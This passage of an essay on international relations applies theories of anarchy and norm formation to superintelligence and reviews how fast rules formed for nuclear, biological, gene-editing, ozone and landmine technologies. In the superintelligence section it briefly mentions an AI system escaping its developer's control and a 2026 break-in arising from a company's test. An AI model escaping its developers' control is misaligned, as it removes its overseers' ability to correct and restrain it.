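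Buzan himself acknowledges that the hope could fail if new military technology upsets a stable balance, governments misread each other, or some cheat. He also warns that deterrence can crowd out politics, so that states deploy weapons where they might have negotiated. Deterrence gives rivals time to develop rules, but they can easily use that time to perfect the deterrent instead.

### Mearsheimer's iron cage

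John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, sees less room for improvement. His article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) covers 226 years of competition among great powers. According to a summary with the same title in the magazine *India's World*, he argues that states "have no choice but to compete" because no higher authority can protect them from one another. A new danger doesn't create such an authority, so a government that follows this reasoning will think it must acquire a powerful new technology before its rivals do.

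Mearsheimer counts nine wars among great powers between 1800 and 1945, and none directly between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He thinks competition changed form but remained intense. Buzan could use the same figures to show that some anarchies are much more dangerous than others.

The figures can't show why the wars stopped. In 1945 the number of great powers fell from several to two and nuclear weapons arrived, so either change might explain the long peace between the superpowers. By Mearsheimer's own dating, the world has been multipolar again since 2017, with three great powers. If they avoid war for several decades, that would suggest the weapons were the cause, but nine years are too few to tell.

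He expects the next fifty years to be more dangerous than the last fifty, with the United States, China and Russia remaining the great powers. He considers at least one major crisis between the United States and China "likely, maybe even highly likely". He also reports that institutions which include all three powers are becoming harder to operate, while Washington and Beijing build separate orders. This hurts the prospects of any rule on technology that needs both of them.

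Donnelly's hunter-gatherer bands are a counterexample to the claim that anarchy forces its members to compete, but Mearsheimer (2025) offers another explanation for conflict in *War and International Politics*. He attributes the prominence of war mainly to the nature of politics, which he considers fundamentally conflictual. But if politics is the cause, a world government would not necessarily end the violence, as civil wars show. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, makes the more practical objection that Mearsheimer sets limits on what states can do and still survive, but says little about how policymakers should deal with the consequences.

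### Why great powers put the nation first

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, began close to Deudney's position. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argued that humanity's ability to destroy itself has made war, the balance of power and the nation-state outdated as means of protection. In his doctoral dissertation, he attributed states' continued reliance on them to the failure of macrosecuritisation. This is Buzan and Ole Wæver's term for the process by which a danger comes to be treated as a threat to all humanity that justifies exceptional measures.

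Within a country, a government can declare an emergency and persuade the public to accept it. Nobody has the authority to do that for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum that reproduces his abstracts, sets out the theory. Leaders choose between two accounts of a danger. In one, humanity has to be protected from a technology. In the other, the nation has to be protected from a rival who might get the technology first. Sears names three variables that help decide which account prevails:

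- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what interests they have
- what political leaders believe about the threats they face

Macrosecuritisation fails when these conditions favour the national account and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". For example, a declining power may refuse to freeze a technology in which it still leads because it expects to need that lead against a rising rival. Its leaders can sincerely believe that the technology endangers everyone and still consider the rival the more urgent problem.

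Sears tested the account on attempts to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, on the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and on AI since 2014. The cases are useful because they differ in technology and degree of success. States failed to agree on atomic control but concluded the biological weapons treaty. However, three cases are too few to separate the effects of three variables, especially when the AI case is unfinished. Leaders' beliefs are also difficult to establish except from their later decisions, and beliefs inferred from a decision can't be used to explain it.

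Even so, Sears identifies an effect that Herz and Deudney underrate. A more powerful technology increases fear of both the technology and the rival who may acquire it, often in the same people. Whether a growing threat produces cooperation depends on which fear grows faster, and the size of the threat doesn't determine that.

He also compared eight leading countries on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI to find which could destroy humanity, and identified the United States, China and Russia. Mearsheimer names the same three as great powers, in the ordinary sense of the term. Having only three parties should make an agreement easier to reach, but any one of them can wreck it.

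In another paper, Sears proposed the anarchy-technology dilemma, the idea that intelligent civilisations may learn to destroy themselves before they build political structures that could prevent it. This would explain why astronomers find no evidence of other civilisations in a universe where intelligent life seems likely. The idea is very weak evidence about politics, since life may be rare or too far away to detect. But it does pose the problem clearly. On this view, the outcome depends on how fast political control develops relative to technology, so a slow advance towards order may still come too late.

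Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, recommends a security policy designed to protect humankind over generations. States and global institutions would carry it out through mutual restraint and resilience. Hobson and Corry (2023), in an article also titled *Existential security*, see a danger in such a policy and ask whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

Humanity can't say what its survival requires, so some government or institution has to decide. A state with the most advanced AI could declare that further development elsewhere threatens everyone, forbid it, and continue its own. Even if the state were right about the threat, others would have reason to regard the rule as domination, and would follow it only as long as the state could compel them. Such a rule would fail the first question of the maturity test, because a state that claims to speak for everybody doesn't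 recognise the others as legitimate parties to the rule.

Sears's two accounts of danger also leave out attachment to weapons as part of a nation's identity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that a need for ontological security, meaning a stable sense of who one is, helps keep nuclear powers from disarming. A government that regards its arsenal as proof of its standing in the world would lose that proof, as well as a means of defence, if it disarmed. This complicates Wendt's argument that the desire for recognition draws states together, because the same desire can make them keep the weapons that divide them.

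### From needing order to getting it

People often fail to create institutions they need. For a shared danger to produce order among rivals, enough of them must see the danger in time and believe that the others see it too. Somebody must then propose terms that the strongest parties will accept, and each party needs some assurance that the rest will comply. The danger alone doesn't guarantee any of these steps, so every theory of how such order arises must identify a further cause.

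| Theory | Effect of a growing threat | Cause the theory still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Herz | States can no longer protect their people | Something that moves loyalty from nations to a larger body |
| Deudney | Anarchy becomes unsafe over wider areas | Founders who can agree on mutual restraints before a disaster |
| Wendt | Denying others recognition becomes costlier | A reason for great powers to give up their privileges |
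| Buzan | Arms races continue, though deterrence may steady them | Leaders who use the calm to settle political disputes |
| Mearsheimer | Rivals have more to compete over | An explanation of why some rivalries stay peaceful or end |
| Sears | Fear of the danger and of the rival both rise | Something that makes great powers see the danger as shared |

Deudney's American example shows how much causes other than danger may have to contribute. Danger from European powers and from each other probably helped the thirteen states to agree in 1787, but they also had a common language, similar laws and the experience of fighting a war together, and they already belonged to a loose confederation. Many other groups of small states have faced dangerous neighbours without forming a union. The American union also broke down in 1861, over a disagreement about slavery that its restraints could not contain.

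European integration supports the hopeful view more strongly, because the parties had recently been enemies. Wendt cites the memory of two world wars as an important reason they integrated. But rivals can learn from catastrophe in this way only if enough people and institutions survive it, so this kind of learning is best suited to dangers that do serious but limited harm. If the first full demonstration of a danger could end civilisation, rivals would have to act on a forecast, which they can dispute much more easily than damage that has already happened.

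A threat may therefore speed up norms most when it produces repeated warnings that everyone can see and nobody can blame entirely on a rival. It is more likely to speed up competition if it grows unnoticed and then appears suddenly, or if it offers a large advantage to whoever moves first. The same technology can have both effects at different times.

### Superintelligence

Deudney and Singh (2024) apply the first view to superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed humans at almost every intellectual task. Superintelligence fits Deudney's premises well because it could attack networks, design weapons or manipulate people in any country, and borders would offer little protection. A state could not make itself safe by controlling its own developers if a foreign developer could still build a dangerous system. On this reasoning, separate national control fails for superintelligence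 as it did for nuclear missiles, and safety requires restraints that bind every state able to build it.

One of Wendt's obstacles may be smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons. Deterrence let nuclear powers live with anarchy because each could expect retaliation if it attacked. But a threat of retaliation doesn't prevent accidents or stop an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a company's test, so such a threat would not have prevented it. If governments concluded that they couldn't deter the worst outcomes, they would find a stand-off less acceptable and joint rules more acceptable.

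They could also conclude the opposite. A state that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive lead may hope to disarm its rivals before they can retaliate, and the rivals may consider striking first to prevent this. This is the fear of "the Other" that Sears describes, with more at stake. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with the research organisation RAND, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

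Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the collection, argues that faster AGI development could enhance strategic stability. Like Buzan in his hope for deterrence, she expects a dangerous technology to steady relations between rivals. Buzan's kind of stability requires each side to know roughly what the other can do. Governments can estimate the number and range of missiles from tests and satellite photographs, but they have no comparable way to observe the abilities of an unreleased AI model, and even its developer may not know them fully.

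Buzan's point about knowledge also applies more strongly to AI than to missiles. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to weapons grade, so inspectors can look for that enrichment. A general-purpose AI system that discovers medicines may use much the same abilities to design poisons, so a state that gave up the dangerous research would often give up the useful research too. AI can also speed up research, including research into better AI, in which case knowledge would drive the arms race faster than Buzan had reason to expect in 1984.

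Deudney's warning about unchecked rulers makes the task even harder. A world authority that held the only superintelligence might end the race between states, but its subjects would then have little chance of restraining it. Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, whereas an authority with a sufficiently capable AI system might need very few of either. States that took Deudney's advice would therefore have to agree, before anyone built such a system, on how to restrain its holder and one another.

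## How do norms take hold, and how long has that taken?

Rivals seldom agree on how to restrain a technology before anyone has it. More often, a few people argue for a rule, most states or companies ignore them for years, and then many adopt it within a short time. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes this pattern as a life cycle with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between the first two.

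### The norm life cycle

Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. All of them did so under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. In the next twenty years about 48 more countries followed, including some whose governments faced no such pressure at home.

Norms emerge when advocates, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for armies to treat them and their medics as neutral. Twelve states accepted the rule in the first Geneva Convention five years later. The words advocates choose can matter a great deal. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called it "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision.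 Advocates also need an organisation to work from, such as the Red Cross or a UN agency.

As a rule of thumb, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. In 1930, a third was about 20 states. By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines.

They add that some of those states must be critical, meaning that the norm would fall short of its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the ban. France and Britain both made them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 probably helped bring in others. More than 120 states signed it that December. A state can also be critical because others respect it, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

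During the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because others have. They want to look legitimate abroad and at home, to belong to the group, and to be well thought of. States that already follow the norm praise those that join and criticise or punish those that don't. A treaty helps by defining what counts as a violation, but suffrage spread without a treaty.

Finally, people stop debating the norm. Hardly anyone now discusses whether women should vote, for example. Professional training can produce this effect too, since doctors and soldiers learn certain rules as part of learning the job. In Wendt's third degree of internalisation, actors follow a norm because they think it right. Internalisation in the sense used here goes a step further, because actors no longer consider doing otherwise.

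Many norms never reach the tipping point. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign failed. According to the research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, norms do better when they are clear, resemble norms that people already accept, and protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. The political scientist Richard Price questions whether a norm's content explains its success. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that states still allow, and that an older prohibition on poison helped sustain the norm against chemical weapons.

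The evidence for the one-third rule is limited to a handful of cases, in which researchers identified the tipping point in hindsight. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or shown how to predict it. The number of adopters is also weak evidence of compliance, since a government can sign a treaty and ignore it. Finnemore and Sikkink's better evidence for a norm is that actors who depart from it feel they have to explain themselves. The United States, for example, gave reasons for keeping its mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had thought mines were wrong.

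They also suggest that norms have begun to form faster. Women's suffrage took about eighty years to reach its tipping point, while the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty. Two cases can't establish a trend, and both authors wrote in the 1990s, when relations among the great powers were unusually good.

### A threshold model of adoption

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a mechanism that could produce tipping points. Each actor has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that actor will. Thresholds differ because actors differ in what they stand to gain or lose by acting.

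Suppose six AI developers are deciding whether to let outside auditors test their models before release. An audit delays each release by some weeks, which hurts a developer less if its rivals accept the same delay. Each developer has a threshold, which is the number of others that must adopt audits before it will. The six thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with a threshold of 0 adopts audits whatever the others do, and the developer with a threshold of 1 follows. Those two are enough for the developer with a threshold of 2, and so on until all six have audits.

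If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, one developer still adopts audits, but none of the others will follow when there is only one adopter. The number of adopters drops from six to one, even though the average threshold rises only from 2.5 to 2.7.

Granovetter writes the general rule as

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the group that has adopted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. In the original group of developers, F(0) is 1/6, F(1/6) is 2/6, and each further step adds another sixth. In the altered group, F(0) and F(1/6) are both 1/6, so adoption gets no further than one developer. In general it stops at the first share r for which F(r) = r.

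Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold for how many others must be rioting before they join. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person does. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that inferring what people want from what their group does is hazardous. By the same reasoning, if only one of six developers accepts audits, the other five may still be close to accepting them.

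This simple version of the model assumes that nobody drops out, but developers can. Suppose all six have audits, and then a new owner takes over the developer with a threshold of 2 and ends its audits. Each of the remaining five now sees only four others with audits, so the one that needs five stops. The one that needs four stops next, then the one that needs three, which leaves two. A norm that every developer follows can therefore lose most of its followers after a single departure, even if the rest wanted it to continue.

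### When only a few actors count

One third of the 193 members of the United Nations is about 65 states, and it makes little difference which state is the sixty-fifth. But one third of six developers is two, and one third of the two leading AI states, the United States and China, is less than one. In groups this small, a percentage is almost meaningless, and whether a norm takes hold depends on which actors join.

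How much a holdout matters depends on the kind of norm. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, and the norm spread anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm cascade needs some of the critical states, but not all. The ban could work without the United States because each army that stops laying mines spares some people, whatever other armies do.

Some AI norms work the same way. If four developers out of six publish their safety tests, outsiders learn about four companies. Other norms can fail if even one developer ignores them. If five developers train their models to refuse help with biological weapons, an attacker can use the sixth model. If five decline to build a system they might not be able to control, the sixth can still build it. Every actor that can create such a danger is critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and a hundred states with no frontier developer can't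 make up for the absence of the United States or China.

The same small number of developers and governments can also speed adoption. Campaigners for a landmine ban had to win over dozens of governments, while a norm among frontier developers could be in place once a few chief executives and two governments accepted it. But there would be no middle stage in which a growing majority isolates the last holdouts, because one holdout may be a sixth of the industry or half of the leading states.

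### Experiments with committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small, determined group can overturn a convention among real people, rather than in an imaginary crowd like Granovetter's. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's answers and did not know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on one name.

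The researchers then added confederates, in proportions that varied between groups, who used a different name every time. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new one at the end. The largest of these minorities was 21% of its group. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% or more, most of the other players switched. Two of the ten groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name took hold only in the one with more. By the end, 72 to 100% of the other players had switched in groups with 25 to 27% confederates, and all of them had at 31%.

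The researchers say that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold rises with the number of past rounds that players take into account, and the participants behaved as if they remembered about nine to thirteen. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a survey of the field, gives estimates from 3.5% to 40%. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), the threshold typically falls between 20 and 30% but varies with who interacts with whom. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) finds that the threshold can be very small in a model where people interact in groups and seldom change their views.

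The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention can also depend on the convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a similar game played by AI language models. It took a larger committed minority to overturn a convention that the models tended to prefer from the start, and in one population the models abandoned a weak convention without any committed minority.

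In the experiment, once everyone in a group uses the same name for a face, a player who uses another name loses money, so the convention lasts without enforcement. A norm of delaying releases for safety tests creates the opposite incentive. If five developers wait two months and the sixth does not, the sixth has the market to itself for two months. Such a norm remains fragile even after every developer has adopted it. The experiment shows how a group can move between conventions that need no enforcement, so it is weak evidence that a quarter of developers could establish a rule that each of them would gain by breaking.

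Groups can get stuck even when nearly everyone would gain from a change. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied 54 groups in which members faced a penalty for choosing differently from the majority. Everyone preferred option A at first, but preferences then shifted towards option B, and the members knew this. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the group would change.

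*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary of their work, reports that none of six 20-person groups changed when members benefited from changing only once 43% of the group had done so. The share who tried never passed 20%. When members set the penalties for nonconformity themselves, many who wanted change still chose high ones because failed attempts led to large losses, and five of six groups stayed with the old option. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 30% or 23%, eleven of twelve groups changed. At the original 43% threshold, ten of twelve groups changed when members either took part in a poll or received exact information about what the others preferred.

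The results with polls and public information suggest that developers who privately favour a rule could help it take hold by all saying so publicly at the same time. Each would then know that the others favour the rule, but could still gain by breaking it afterwards.

### Six technologies and their dates

Historical cases are slower but more realistic tests. The table gives dates for rules about six technologies, with separate rows for four norms on nuclear weapons because their outcomes differed so much.

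| Norm | First warning or capability | First shared rule | Binding instrument | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | 1945, first bombs | None; the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 | None | None to assess |
| No nuclear tests above ground | 1954, fallout from an American test | 1958, a moratorium by three powers | 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty | Moratorium collapsed in 1961; treaty members have kept the ban, but France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980 |
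| No spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1961, UN resolution | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | Nine states have the weapons |
| No use of nuclear weapons | 1945, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Unwritten; tentative by about 1960 | None that nuclear-armed states accept | No use in war since 1945 |
| No biological weapons | 1915, German sabotage with animal diseases | 1925, Geneva Protocol against use | 1972, Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | Large secret Soviet programme |
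| Safe recombinant DNA research | 1973, first engineered bacteria | 1974, voluntary moratorium | 1976, US guidelines for federally funded laboratories | Good, with a few known breaches |
| No ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, first scientific warning | 1985, Vienna Convention, without required cuts | 1987, Montreal Protocol, in force from 1989 | About 99% phased out |
| No anti-personnel landmines | 1974, Red Cross expert meetings | 1980, limits on use | 1997, Ottawa treaty, in force from 1999 | Good among most members; several military powers never joined |
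| No heritable gene editing | 2012, CRISPR editing tool | 2015, statement by a scientific summit | No global treaty; national laws in many countries | One publicly known breach, in 2018 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Landmines existed long before 1974, but the organised campaign to ban them began only in 1992, five years before the treaty. The test ban took nine years if the count starts at the first major fallout scandal, and eighteen if it starts at the first nuclear explosion.

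### Nuclear weapons

Governments were quick to propose rules for the atomic bomb. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. No state could veto punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The plan needed the agreement of only two main powers, but the Soviet Union refused because it wanted the bombs destroyed first. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

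The test ban had a much narrower aim. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force and spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests grew in many countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the Americans soon followed. After the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war, the three governments agreed in 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, so all three could continue to develop their weapons.

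The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids the other members to acquire them. Inspectors check those other members' civilian nuclear sites. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain some of that restraint, but the low number is still substantial evidence that the treaty has worked.

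An old norm can still lose support. In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed text, as the previous two had. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that a single regional dispute also blocked agreement in both 2015 and 2022. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had removed a call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found states divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The NPT remains in force, and a failed conference doesn't itself spread nuclear weapons, but it makes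 the treaty's bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states harder to defend.

The best-known nuclear norm is not in any treaty that the nuclear powers accept. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) calls this norm the nuclear taboo and defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, which is the belief that such use is wrong, from non-use itself. In the 1950s, senior American officials expected the use of nuclear weapons to become acceptable. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that this would happen everywhere once states could get the weapons.

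A worldwide protest movement, non-nuclear states and the United Nations pressed for a ban on using nuclear weapons, which the American government resisted for years. According to Tannenwald, the superpower stalemate contributed to the taboo only from the 1960s, when a tentative one already existed. Later agreements, such as nuclear-weapon-free zones, reduced the situations in which a government could easily justify using the bomb.

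Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, and that a norm against their use helped restrain states. The United States did not use its nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, even though its opponents there had none. This supports her account but doesn't prove it, because American leaders also had to consider how the Soviet Union or China might respond and whether the bombs would be militarily useful.

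Surveys also raise doubts about the nuclear taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths* reports an "impressive, if contested" body of evidence that norms limit public support for nuclear use less than scholars had thought, although it criticises this research for setting norms against rational calculation. A survey of the public can't establish what presidents and generals believe, so the taboo may be real among leaders even if it is weaker among voters. Weakness among voters would still matter, because a leader who wanted to break the taboo would face less resistance at home.

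The nuclear taboo complicates the claim that critical states decide whether a norm takes hold. States without nuclear weapons helped create a norm that the United States, a critical state and the strongest nuclear power, opposed. But they could not stop the United States from using its weapons, and the norm worked because American leaders came to accept it, or at least acted as if they had. Outside pressure took fifteen or twenty years to bring about that change, and nobody happened to use the bomb in that time.

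### Biological weapons

In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, states agreed not to use bacteriological weapons against one another, though they could still produce them. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, spread plague and other diseases in China during its war there. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. His advisers saw little military need for biological weapons when the country had nuclear ones, and thought that cheap biological arsenals in smaller states would reduce America's advantage. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned developing or possessing such weapons. Sears counted it as a case in which great powers came to treat something as a danger to everyone.

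The Soviet Union signed the convention and soon expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Defectors began describing the programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed.

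The convention had no inspectors, so no one could confirm the suspicions that Sverdlovsk had aroused. States later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The secrecy of the Soviet programme is some evidence of a norm, since a government has less reason to hide conduct that others would accept. But secrecy also had strategic value, because an open programme would have led other states to rearm. The norm met the maturity test for agreed content but failed it for costly compliance, and the failure remained hidden for most of a generation.

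### Recombinant DNA and gene editing

Biologists made the fastest rule in the table. In 1973 they learned to move genes from other organisms into bacteria, and some worried that an altered microbe might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter that asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned those precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

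Few breaches came to light. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the institutes had approved it, and said that they had destroyed the results. But researchers gave up little by complying. The pause lasted only months, and most experiments could go ahead in sealed laboratories or with weakened bacteria. Laboratories that broke the guidelines also risked losing their federal funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many followed them voluntarily. When the feared accidents did not happen, the institutes relaxed the rules within a few years.

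Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo in ways that its descendants inherit, began similarly. CRISPR made editing cheap and fairly precise in 2012. Three years later, an international summit declared it irresponsible to create edited children until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

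The reaction shows that a norm existed, but the norm had failed to stop a determined person with modest resources, and his colleagues learned of the breach too late to undo it. China has since made such work a crime, but in 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing. The norm must now hold in companies whose investors may profit if it ends, a problem the biologists of 1974 did not yet have to worry about.

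### Ozone and landmines

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within several years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, before researchers had settled the cause, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production, and they later tightened the agreement until it required a phase-out.

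For most of the companies and countries involved, joining the Montreal Protocol became more profitable than staying out. The main CFC producers were large chemical firms in a few countries. DuPont, the largest, expected to sell substitutes, and a common rule would keep rivals from undercutting it with CFCs. The protocol restricted trade with non-members, so countries outside it lost customers and supplies. Richer members also paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they detected an unexpected rise in emissions and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

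The landmine treaty is a harder case, because soldiers value mines and nothing fully replaces them. Most members destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on a huge scale, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. Their withdrawals had taken effect by early 2026. These states kept to the norm until they thought they might need mines, a failure of durability that took a quarter of a century to appear.

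### What shortened or lengthened the wait

The next table lists four conditions that might explain the differences. The years run from the first date in the earlier table to agreement on a binding instrument, where there is one.

| Norm | Years | Actors who could block it | Visible harm before the rule | Substitute | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International atomic control | None after 81 | Two states | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | Inspection proposed |
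| Atmospheric test ban | 9 | Three states | Fallout | Underground tests | Easy from a distance |
| Non-proliferation | 23 | Superpowers, then many others | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Allied protection, civilian technology | Inspectors |
| Biological weapons ban | 57 | Two or three states | Attacks in China | Nuclear weapons, for the leading powers | None |
| Recombinant DNA rules | 3 | A small profession | None | Sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria | Funding agencies |
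| Ozone rules | 13 | A few large producers | Antarctic ozone loss | New chemicals | Measurements of the air |
| Landmine ban | 23 | Few; it proceeded without several powers | Many thousands of casualties | Partial | Limited |
| Heritable editing ban | None after 14 | Any state that hosts clinics | Children born in 2018 | Embryo screening | Difficult |

Agreement did not always come quickly when only a few governments were involved. Two governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan even though the bomb had alarmed them both, while three managed to agree on the test ban.

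Visible harm helped mainly when a specific, limited rule would reduce it. People frightened by fallout could demand an end to open-air nuclear tests. The destruction of Hiroshima was far worse, but the proposed remedy required the superpowers to give up control of their most important weapon. The biologists acted without a disaster, so visible harm isn't necessary. They restrained their own work for a short time and shared a fairly clear idea of how an accident could happen.

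The availability of substitutes best fits the pattern of which norms took hold. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground, the United States gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones, and chemical companies changed their products. States that regarded mines as essential mostly stayed out of the ban. In none of these cases did a leading power give up a technology that it considered decisive and could not replace. The sample is small and I would not treat this as a law, but anyone whose proposal depends on an exception needs to explain why one would occur.

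Outside checks affected whether countries complied more than how quickly they reached agreement. The biological weapons convention has no inspections. Requiring them might have slowed negotiations, but without them the Soviet Union could cheat for twenty years. The test ban covered only tests that each side could detect, so it was quick to negotiate and hard to evade. Rivals who can't check compliance with a broad rule may have to accept a narrower one if they want a rule they can rely on.

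Rules for AI developers differ in the same respects. A duty to test models and improve safeguards resembles the DNA guidelines because developers can continue their work. Under a ban on building the most capable systems, developers and states would have to give up what they are competing for, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the norms that succeeded, so a list like this one makes norms seem faster and more reliable than they are. Six of the nine norms have a binding instrument, which took 3, 9, 13, 23, 23 and 57 years, with a median of 18. The other three still have none. So far, the wait has been 81 years each for international atomic control and a binding rule against nuclear use, and 14 years for heritable gene editing. Including these unfinished waits raises the median to 23 years, no matter when states agree on gene editing.

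Counting less famous failures would raise the figure. In 1899, states meeting in The Hague renounced shells designed to spread poison gas, but the main armies fired them in enormous numbers in the First World War. A treaty banning all nuclear tests, including underground ones, opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed ending the production of material for nuclear bombs, but they have not concluded a treaty.

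A smaller bias works in the other direction, because a norm that prevents harm early leaves historians little to write about. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had deployed them widely. Few people have heard of that agreement. Armies also had many other ways to disable an enemy, so they lost little by giving up the lasers.

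## How far do capabilities move while a norm is forming?

Binding rules on dangerous technologies have typically taken about two decades, but whether a rule arrives in time also depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime. Landmines worked much the same way in 1997 as in 1974, so campaigners could spend 23 years on a ban and still be dealing with largely the same weapon. AI systems change a great deal in one year. How far a rule falls behind them depends on why rules lag and on which change in the technology the rule has to keep up with.

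### Three explanations of lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag in 1922. He thought that in modern times material things, such as machines and factories, usually change first, and the customs, laws and policies by which people adjust to them change later, sometimes by many years. Factory machinery injured far more workers than hand tools had, but for decades an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. Germany introduced automatic compensation in 1884, but most American states did not do so until after 1910.

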